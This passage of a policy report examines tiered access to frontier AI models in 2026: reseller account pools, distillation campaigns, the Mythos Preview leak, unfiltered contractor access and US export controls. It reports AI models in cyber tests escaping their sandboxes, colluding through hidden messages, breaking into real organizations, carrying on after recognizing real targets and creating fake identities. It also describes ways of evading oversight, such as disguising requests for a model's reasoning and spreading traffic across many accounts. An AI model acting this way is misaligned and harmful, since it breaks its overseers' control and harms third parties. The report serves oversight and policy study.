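| Gemini 2.5 Flash, harmfulness under one jailbreak | 0.90 | 0.67–0.68 at all three services |
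| GPT-5-mini, harmfulness under another jailbreak | 0.02 | 0.04 at one service |

Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity check at all three services, so the sharp drop in its medical score needs another explanation. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services saved money by limiting the model's reasoning, but they could not confirm this from outside. Price did not seem to predict how much accuracy a buyer lost, though 24 endpoints are too few to rule out a modest connection.

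Resold models scored higher than the official ones on harmfulness in some tests and lower in others. A lower score does not mean that a resold model is safer, since a model that reasons badly may give harmful answers that are useless. Either change is a problem for researchers, because someone who tests a jailbreak through a reseller may publish a conclusion about GPT-5 or Gemini that nobody can reproduce on the official model.

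Model swapping also makes resale less useful to criminals. Someone who pays for Claude to help with an attack may receive answers from a small Qwen model, which they could have downloaded for free. The 45.83% figure is not a current estimate for the whole market, because the three services were not a random sample and the models are now old.

### What the provider can no longer see

Anthropic's classifiers can screen resold requests like any others, so buying ordinary access to Fable does not unlock exploit writing. But the provider loses the link between a request and the person who sent it, because the account and network address belong to somebody else and one account may carry requests from many customers.

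Suppose a provider reviews any account that sends three suspicious requests in a month. A criminal who sends 50 from one account will quickly trigger a review. If a reseller spreads those requests randomly over 200 accounts, the chance that any account reaches three is only about one in three. If the provider then bans that account, the reseller loses 0.5% of its pool, and the criminal's access is unaffected.

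Real account pools can be much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its most suspicious traffic with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

Providers can instead look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods or coordinated request timing. Anthropic has caught large operations this way because they repeated similar requests tens of thousands of times. A person who needs only a few dozen varied answers leaves far fewer patterns to detect. Qian makes the same point about an attack split into innocent-looking steps and sent through different accounts.

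Kirk notes that when a criminal uses stolen AI access in an attack, the activity is much harder to trace to its source. The provider's records may lead investigators to a victim whose key was stolen, or to a reseller that kept no record of its customers.

### The limits of identity checks

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. This check can confirm who opened an account, but not who writes the requests sent through it. Qian reports that recruiters travel to poorer countries to find people who will complete the verification. A similar black market already existed for Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises, with scans from Cambodia and Kenya selling for under $30. People who sell their identity this way could later be investigated for what a stranger did with the account.

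Many users never face the check. Qian herself used Claude from mainland China through a connection that made her appear to be in Singapore, and she didn't trigger it.

Identity checks can still make resale more expensive. If each verified identity cost $30, as in the Worldcoin trade, replacing a pool of 20,000 accounts would cost $600,000. A reseller that charges a tenth of the official price might struggle to recover that if the provider banned accounts quickly. The price of a verified Claude account could be quite different. Suppliers may also get past the check with forged documents or computer-generated faces, which cost less than recruiting people.

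Okta recommends that AI companies require a passkey, a login credential tied to a particular device, which bots cannot create in bulk. It has not seen passkeys in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks, though it sells software for adopting them. OpenAI similarly requires individual Daybreak members to own a hardware key. But neither measure stops a genuine account holder from forwarding other people's requests.

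API keys are a particular weakness because anyone who copies a key can use it. Okta advises companies to replace permanent keys with short-lived credentials, and Kirk recommends accepting a key only from approved networks, which OpenAI does by default for GPT-6 Cyber. Without such limits, a key may stay on the market for months.

Lenhard expects stricter checks at AI companies to push abuse towards businesses that build products on their models. Strangers could then use a shop's poorly protected support chatbot for programming work, and the shop would have to pay for it, even though it may have less money and expertise than the AI company.

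### Is privileged access for sale?

The known sellers mostly advertise models that anyone in a supported country can buy. Poison Claude offered Sonnet 4.6 and three versions of Opus, while Ecomagent offered similar Claude models and an OpenAI coding model. Gizmodo's *There's a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins* describes a trade in Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Cursor accounts. Neither Qian's article nor *Free tokens for sale* mentions anyone offering access to Mythos or Daybreak.

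Privileged accounts are poorly suited to this business. Resellers depend on accounts they can replace within hours, but a privileged account requires days of vetting and is tied to an organization the provider knows. Anyone who obtained one, for instance by stealing it from a vetted user, would have reason to keep it or offer it privately to a few buyers. The lack of public advertisements is therefore only weak evidence that nobody sells privileged access.

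Anthropic reported in February that it had tightened verification for educational accounts, startups and security research programs because people exploited these routes most often to set up fraudulent accounts. This gives some cause for concern, though Anthropic doesn't specify whether anyone who got in through a security research program also received weaker safeguards, or just free or cheaper usage.

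Buyers would have trouble telling real privileged access from a fake. They might test an account by asking for an exploit that the public version of Claude refuses to write. But GLM-5.2 completed such tasks without refusing when CAISI left out the malicious purpose, so a dishonest seller could pass off GLM-5.2 as an unlocked Claude.

On this evidence, resale mainly closes regional and price gaps and leaves the safeguard gap largely intact. In the simple model of total risk, a misuser who buys ordinary access to Fable still has to jailbreak it to reach the full harm *h*. Resale makes the attempt cheaper and the loss of an account less of a setback. Most buyers are harmless, but their money keeps the resellers in business and their traffic hides the few who are dangerous.

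Cheaper official access could shrink this market. Zhang and colleagues suggest academic discounts, sponsored access, and collaborations in which a researcher in a supported country runs the tests. These measures would help the scientists in their survey, but not a Chinese company that Anthropic refuses on principle to serve.

### Copying models through resold accounts

AI companies routinely and legitimately distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. A competitor can also distill somebody else's model without permission, but this takes far more answers than one person would normally request, so the competitor needs many accounts.

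A lab can train a weaker model to imitate a strong model's answers. It can also have the strong model grade the weaker model's attempts and train the weaker model to earn higher grades, or have the strong model write thousands of new tasks for the weaker model to practice on. Explanations of how the strong model reached an answer are especially valuable because the weaker model can learn the method as well as the answer.

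Anthropic described three campaigns in February 2026 and a much larger one in September, which it attributed to Alibaba. The September figures come from Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

| Company Anthropic named | Exchanges with Claude | What the campaign sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
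| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, control of a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million, May to July 2026 | Reasoning of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 |

The three February campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which averaged around 700 exchanges each. Anthropic linked more than 3,500 accounts to Alibaba's campaign. If those accounts carried all the traffic, they averaged around 43,000 exchanges each. The number of accounts is therefore a poor guide to the amount of copying.

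Anthropic released a new Claude model while it was monitoring MiniMax's campaign to copy Claude. Within 24 hours, MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model.

Anthropic says it attributed each of the February campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. The three labs had not responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. According to Michigan Public (2026), OpenAI made similar allegations in a February letter to US lawmakers.

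On April 23, Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, also accused groups based mostly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill AI models, in a memo reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’ to Distill AI* quotes the memo's claim that the campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaks.

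Qian objects that the memo and Anthropic's February report both treat the proxy networks as if a few labs had designed them to copy models. Qian and Lawfare both say that many kinds of users finance the trade. If so, punishing those labs would remove some large customers but leave most resellers in business.

### Defenses against distillation

Anthropic uses classifiers to detect distillation, including attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning. The company shares technical clues with other labs, cloud companies and the authorities. It is also developing ways to make answers less useful for training without making them worse for ordinary customers.

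Claude normally shows users only a summary of its reasoning, which leaves less material for anyone trying to copy the model. *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026) reports that some campaigns got around this, for instance by disguising a request for the full reasoning as a translation job.

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI recommended in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions that carry a whole company's traffic. They also advised AI companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect copying, so that the stolen answers are worth less.

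Altering answers could harm innocent customers. A business that sends thousands of similar requests may be mistaken for a copier, and it would have no way of knowing that its answers were worse. Anthropic has already had to reverse one such measure, Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research. Determined copiers may also notice the change, since the three agencies report that some already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

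Sharing information would help companies recognize a campaign that uses several of their models at once, but competitors worry that it could break antitrust law. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that narrow sharing of security information would probably be legal, but that cautious company lawyers will limit it until the government issues clear guidance. US regulators set a precedent in 2014 when they issued guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks.

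The day before the White House memo, a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill that would require the government to identify the copiers and the networks that supply them with accounts. The president could then impose sanctions but would not have to. Just Security considers this discretion useful because the government could withhold sanctions in return for a lab ending its campaign. Industry groups have warned about the burden of checking customers, which would fall mainly on cloud companies.

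### How much copying narrows the gap

The three US agencies describe distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Anthropic makes a somewhat weaker claim, that the labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on what they extract from American models. Both infer this largely from the scale and persistence of the campaigns.

The labs probably found distillation useful, given the effort they put into it, but the number of exchanges doesn't show how much a model improved. DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges in Anthropic's February report, although it was the best known of the three labs. A few thousand well-chosen reasoning problems may improve a model more than millions of routine coding requests. Just Security, which favors strong action against the labs, acknowledges that the public record does not yet show how much any of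 them relies on distillation.

The agencies also list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek had copied by mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until late September. They allege that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But by the end of July, Fable had been on sale for only a few weeks in total, and AISI and CAISI had already tested Kimi K3. If the allegation is right, the data can only have shaped a late stage of training, so it is unlikely to explain most of what Kimi K3 can do.

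Even the White House acknowledges in its memo that copied models do not match the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Someone copying a model sees its answers but not its weights or training data, and must first build a capable model to learn much from those answers.

Political and commercial interests make the dispute harder to judge. Anthropic supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. If Chinese labs advance by copying, their progress is weaker evidence that those restrictions have failed. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai attributes the American response to unease about China's progress, especially in open-source models.

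Better evidence would come from training the same model with and without the copied answers, which only the labs can do. Outsiders could check whether a lab's models fall further behind after a provider cuts off the lab's accounts, but they would need to allow for changes in the lab's chip supply and for any copied data it had already stored. The House bill would require the government to assess the role of distillation at each lab.

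Tiers limit what a lab can learn by training its own model on the public version's answers. Fable's classifiers stop it from writing exploits, so its answers contain few examples for another model to imitate. They do contain a lot of skilled programming, which is part of the same ability, and a lab can train the rest separately. A resold Mythos account could supply the missing examples, so even one could be worth more to such a lab than thousands of ordinary accounts.

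## Misuse, theft and accidents in the privileged tier

The simple model of total risk gave each privileged account a probability *q* that its owner misuses it or somebody steals it. It left out the dangers that a supplier can let in people who have no account and that an AI model with fewer safeguards can do damage nobody asked for.

### How a small opening becomes a large one

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, consulted 39 experts on the security risks of giving outsiders access to closed frontier models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports the results. The Google-supported project covers outside evaluators rather than customers, but both groups may use a strong model on the developer's servers with some of its safeguards off.

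The pathways they describe often start with an ordinary lapse, such as a leaked password, an exposed file, or access that stays active after a contract ends. Exploiting these lapses takes little skill. The intruder can then do harm immediately or work towards deeper access, for example to the model's weights. In the worst outcomes, the intruder gets a working copy of the model or uses it in real attacks.

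RUSI's access–risk matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without this access, "medium" that the access helps but is not the main route, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. These are some of the ratings:

| Kind of access | Bypassing safeguards | Harmful use | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts permission |
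|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending requests and reading answers | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | Medium | Medium | Medium | Not rated |
| Changing the model's internals | High | High | Medium | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Low | Medium | High | High |

Privileged customers belong in the first row, which Hurel and colleagues consider one of the least risky overall, but that rating understates the risk for some customers. Someone who stole a Daybreak Red account could use the model for harm immediately, because it rarely refuses advanced cyber requests. With an evaluator's account, an attacker usually still has to defeat the model's safeguards.

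The ratings are based on published research, known incidents and expert judgment, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They help a provider decide what to protect first, but nobody can derive *q* from them.

### Vetted users who turn attacker

Vetting can establish who someone is and where they work, but not what they will do next. In 2025, US prosecutors charged people who worked in ransomware response with carrying out ransomware attacks. Two of them, an incident response manager and a ransomware negotiator, pleaded guilty that December. The case did not concern access to AI, but trusted access programs look for applicants in these jobs, and both men would probably have passed an identity and employment check.

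Anthropic still blocks verified members from using its models to write ransomware. That would not have stopped this scheme, because the attackers used ransomware that a criminal group had already developed. Help with breaking into networks would have been more useful to them, and some verified members can get it because honest penetration testers need it. A provider could reduce this risk by asking the owner of the target system to confirm the test, but this would slow down every legitimate customer.

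Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* describes no attacks using Mythos, but this is weak reassurance because an attack by a security professional may look like ordinary security work.

Lab employees can take more than a model's answers. In one case cited by Hurel and colleagues, prosecutors accused a former Google employee of stealing information about the hardware and software behind the company's AI supercomputers.

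### Stolen accounts and keys

A thief who takes over a vetted account gets abilities meant only for its owner. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights Anthropic's warning that attackers can also use a compromised account or API key against the customer's own systems, data, employees or clients. Anthropic had seen such attacks, and caught several only by looking across a customer's traffic rather than at single requests. An account at a software company may be especially valuable because its history can include flaws the company has not yet fixed.

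Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys, permissions limited to what each person needs, and a check of the recipient's security before access begins. A hardware key protects strongly against phishing because it responds only to the genuine website, so someone fooled by a fake login page has nothing useful to give away.

However, attackers can sometimes skip the login by stealing a token, which shows a system that somebody has already logged in. In August 2025, Google reported that thieves had stolen tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases. With these tokens, the thieves could extract large volumes of data. Copied API keys create the same problem. OpenAI requires API requests to GPT-6 Cyber to come from approved networks, which protects against this better than a hardware key does, unless the thief is already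 inside the customer's network.

### The Mythos Preview leak

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, for a limited set of organizations. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a group had been using the model without permission since the day of the announcement.

The group was a handful of people in a private Discord channel devoted to finding out about unreleased AI models. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they got in with the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group guessed the model's web address from the format Anthropic used for other models. They had learned about Anthropic's practices partly from an earlier data breach at the AI training startup Mercor, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI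 model Mythos* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* gives a slightly different account of who took part, describing the others as the contract worker's colleagues.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments." It said it had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond that environment or affected its own systems.

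Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that the group could use the model. The claim that the group used Mythos regularly, but not for cybersecurity, comes from an unnamed person familiar with the matter. Anyone close to the group would have reason to deny that it used the model for cybersecurity, and a demonstration cannot show what its members did on other days.

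Anthropic published more details in August in a risk report that describes a leak in April. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarizes the report's findings.

| | Bloomberg's account, April | Anthropic's statement, April | Anthropic's risk report, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| How they got in | A contractor's access and a guess at the model's address | Through a vendor's environment, if the report was true | A few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key |
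| How long it lasted | From April 7 until at least April 21 | Not stated | Several weeks, about two of them with Mythos Preview |
| What they used it for | Regular use, but no cyberattacks | Not stated | Use of models outside their assigned work |
| What else they reached | Not stated | No sign of access beyond the vendor | No model weights, customer data or core networks |

The risk report probably describes the same leak, because the month, the contractors and the two weeks all match. However, The Next Web does not say they are the same, and the descriptions of how people got in differ. Both descriptions could be true if a contractor used the API key together with a guessed address.

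Anthropic says an outsider tipped it off and that it contained the leak within 90 minutes of learning about it. The response was fast, but the need for a tip means Anthropic's own monitoring had missed unauthorized use of its most restricted model, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. During that time, the model was running without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests.

A web address that is hard to guess offers little protection. Anthropic could have prevented the leak by making its servers check whether each key had permission to use the requested model. The contractor's credentials would then have worked only for the models the job required.

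David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. Even a small risk at each company adds up. If each organization had an independent 2% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 64% with 50 organizations and 98% with 200. The 2% is invented, but the increase from 50 to 200 organizations roughly matches Project Glasswing's growth in June. Including Anthropic's own suppliers would raise the risk further.

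The leak shows that one cooperative employee at a supplier might be enough to gain access, and a foreign intelligence service has more ways to recruit such a person than a Discord group does. Lindner also concluded that China must already have had access, but the leak does not show this.

Anthropic could cut off the outsiders' access, but Meta could not do so in 2023, after it gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the weights appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

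### Fifty thousand contractors without filters

The risk report disclosed a much larger gap on the platforms where contractors chat with Claude and rate its answers to help train it. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run there. About 50,000 people had this access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

Outside vendors had screened these people, and Anthropic now thinks a malicious actor could probably have got a job with one of those vendors. A software setting intended for internal use had turned off the blocking. It had also turned off the record of suspicious requests, so nobody reviewed them.

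When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent in those 11 months. Sonnet flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, which left 62 for staff to examine. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have served either a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

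Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The review could have missed misuse that Sonnet did not recognize, but a large operation would have been hard to overlook. Anthropic also concluded that it probably has other such gaps that it does not know about.

The number of privileged accounts, *V*, can be much larger than the number of customers in trusted access programs. For almost a year, far more people could use Claude without its biology filters than Anthropic later planned to admit to its program for life scientists.

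### When the model does the damage

AI companies' staff and testing partners have the most privileged access. They use models before anyone else, and they often turn safeguards off to measure the most dangerous things a model can do. The test environment is then the only protection for the outside world.

The July break-in at Hugging Face began while OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. The models had no direct internet access (OpenAI, 2026), but they found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages, used it to get online, and searched Hugging Face's systems for the test's solutions.

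A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many copies of it were working on separate tasks and were not supposed to communicate. They found a way to leave each other messages, then shared stolen credentials and divided up the work. A few refused to join in. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the copies discussed were among those 198. The models apparently kept trying riskier methods because they had no acceptable way to give up. The break-in did not improve their scores.

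OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of three real organizations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which provided the test environment.

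| Model | What it did | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Continued in all four runs |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Considered the possibility, then wrongly decided it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

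The newest model behaved best, but three incidents under different conditions are too few to establish a trend. The two organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins, even though Claude used basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords.

Anthropic blames these incidents mainly on the faulty test setup rather than on the models' goals. This explanation is fair for much of what happened, since the models had instructions to attack and false information about where they were. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which recognized real systems and carried on, and Anthropic itself criticizes how far Mythos 5 went. To publish its package, Mythos 5 needed an email account, which required a phone number, and it tried several ways to get money for one before it found a free email service.

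A follow-up letter from Casar's office in the US Congress complained that Anthropic had not fully explained how close the model came to getting the money, or whether it could rule out further incidents, which it could not. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found four evaluations, all built by the same partner, in which models had reached the open internet. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports the additional case of unauthorized access.

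Government testers have had accidents too. During an AISI evaluation in July, Mythos 5 created fake identities and used them to submit malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share and edit software. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic called this behavior severe.

These accidents result directly from removing safeguards. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did in its three incidents. OpenAI found that the instructions and software surrounding a model in ChatGPT can reduce its tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Both are the companies' own estimates, made afterwards. If they are roughly right, an ordinary Fable user is very unlikely to cause such an accident, but a vetted customer who runs an agent with the cyber safeguards lifted could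 cause one without bad intent. Customers can reduce this risk themselves, since clear safety instructions eliminated attacks on the wrong targets in OpenAI's later test of GPT-6 Cyber.

The incidents also led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low." Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty and thinks its original arguments may still support the lower rating.

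### Is a small group easier to watch?

Supporters of tiers can reply that a provider has a much better chance of supervising a few thousand named users than hundreds of millions of strangers. It can compare each customer's activity with their stated plans and phone them if something looks wrong. Vetted users could also lose their jobs and reputations if they were caught misusing the model.

Some of the evidence suggests that a provider can investigate a privileged group quickly when it has kept the records and knows what to look for. Anthropic began its review of the 141,006 test runs on July 23 and had found all three incidents by the next day. It also narrowed 133 million contractor exchanges to 62 conversations that people had to read.

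The companies have been much worse at noticing trouble in the first place. Anthropic learned of the contractors' use of Mythos Preview from an outside tip. Its earliest test incidents happened in April, and it found them in July only because a competitor had disclosed something similar. One of OpenAI's teams saw forbidden messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not understand what those signs meant. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19, eight days after its models first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

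OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it had not applied them to these tests. It estimates that the current version of those monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The contractors' chats had a similar gap in monitoring, because the setting that removed the filters also removed the record of flagged requests. In both cases, the company dropped safeguards for a small group it trusted and also monitored that group less.

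Exemptions from data retention could repeat this mistake with customers. Anthropic cannot look for account takeovers in traffic that it does not keep. Large organizations with sensitive systems are the most likely to have negotiated an exemption, and their accounts are also the most attractive to steal. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards should help, but until a customer has it, the claim that privileged users are closely logged does not fully apply to them.

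Strict login rules protect against fewer problems than one might expect. A hardware key doesn't stop a dishonest member from misusing their access, and it would not have stopped the Mythos Preview leak, because the contractor had valid access. Credentials that expire automatically, as Hurel and colleagues recommend, would at least limit how long an unnoticed leak lasts.

Having few privileged users therefore helps a provider catch misuse only if it monitors them. Providers could test this by asking a trusted colleague to misuse a privileged account, without warning the security team, and timing how long anyone takes to react. They could then publish the results for each tier, including customers with retention exemptions and the company's own staff.

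## Who decides who gets the strongest models

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves who got privileged access. That month the US government began to take part in the decision, at first by invitation and then by order.

### A voluntary order

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, gives the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) the job of deciding which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The tests behind that decision are classified. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners," and can choose those partners together with the government. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not authorize mandatory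 licensing or approval.

The administration had reportedly considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea because, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), Trump did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a draft in May gave the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14. The 30 days look like a compromise, and nobody has publicly explained why a cyber review needs that long.

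### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on June 9. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable beforehand and approved its release, according to teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the ban covered its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

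Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which, as Harvard Law Review explains, confidentially tells one company that it now needs a license to export something. Such letters can be issued quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The June 2 order did not prevent the letter either, because it only declined to create a licensing requirement and left existing export law alone.

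Lutnick's stated reason for the directive was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown finds some public basis for this fear in the models' reported offensive abilities, but it knows of no precedent for requiring a license for every foreigner on such grounds, whatever their country or purpose (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Rep. Liccardo's office asked what facts supported the directive (*Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026).

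Officials also feared that users could get around Fable's safeguards, a concern prompted by the Amazon researchers' report. In one case, Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and similarly found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. He said almost nobody in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the directive. More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to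 iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

Anthropic's tests support Stamos's view of the behavior that Amazon reported. They don't show how dangerous a complete jailbreak of Fable would be, since that would unlock abilities that Haiku lacks. The government could reasonably worry about this, but a narrow bypass was weak evidence for recalling the model on those grounds. According to Anthropic, Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the concern, and officials had described their evidence only verbally.

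### Approved customers

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Fable remained blocked, even though it has the stronger safeguards. This makes more sense if the government cared most about knowing who the users were, which was possible for a short list of organizations but not for the public.

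The same day, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol but offered it only to about 20 customers, whom it did not name. Accounts of the government's role differ. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a small group of partners whose names the company had shared with the government, at the government's request. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that the administration approved the customers.

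OpenAI objected to making this process "the long-term default," arguing that it kept the best tools from users, companies, cyber defenders and foreign partners who needed them. It accepted the limits as the quickest route to a general release and hoped for a repeatable process later. OpenAI earns more from a wide release, but its point about defenders is still valid, since most of them were not among the 20 with access.

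Commerce lifted its controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* links the decision to security commitments by Anthropic, which promised designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, advance copies of its threat reports, and computing power for government tests. But Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what had resolved the original concern about foreign nationals.

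OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the general public on July 9. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part in approving the release. Quartz (2026) reports that CAISI evaluated the model and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Altman called the process collaborative and said a company has to be confident in its safety claims to release a powerful model widely.

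### The rules in December 2026

The executive order still describes a voluntary process. But in July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the government would decide which companies got new frontier models, according to a repost by ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). One of them said the government would do this through Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for software flaws. The order gives Gold Eagle only the job of coordinating how flaws are found and fixed.

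A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said companies decide the timing and scope. This is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's statement, quoted by Axios, that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5."

The detailed framework for these reviews is secret. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported in August that it was complete, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released it. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the system "de facto" licensing and asked which models it covered.

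Congress has not replaced this arrangement with a law. Rep. Lori Trahan, who co-wrote one of the bills to regulate frontier AI, complained in June that appointees were choosing companies: "No law. No process. No oversight." Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals that have not passed, including a revised version of her bill.

Developers therefore face no general requirement to get a license before releasing a model in the US. However, Commerce could send another letter like the one Anthropic received, and a company that knows this may treat a voluntary review as compulsory.

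### What exclusive access is worth

A company with early access to a stronger model can fix its products, write software and do research before its competitors can. It may also win customers who see the access as a sign of trust. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* suggests that being named a trusted partner may be worth more to a company than staying outside the group. Some firms in Project Glasswing, such as Apple and Microsoft, already had many advantages.

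The power to delay a model also affects competition between AI companies. While Fable was off the market, OpenAI could keep selling its existing models, but it then had to hold back its own new model for 13 days. Both companies had staff who could negotiate with cabinet members. A small developer may not have such staff or know the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies had read the unpublished framework while open-source developers were largely left out.

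Early access gives the US government a military advantage. The NSA, which decides which models the order covers, also breaks into foreign systems to gather intelligence, and a model that finds unknown flaws would help it do so. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models it receives, but it doesn't specify those limits or require anyone to publish them.

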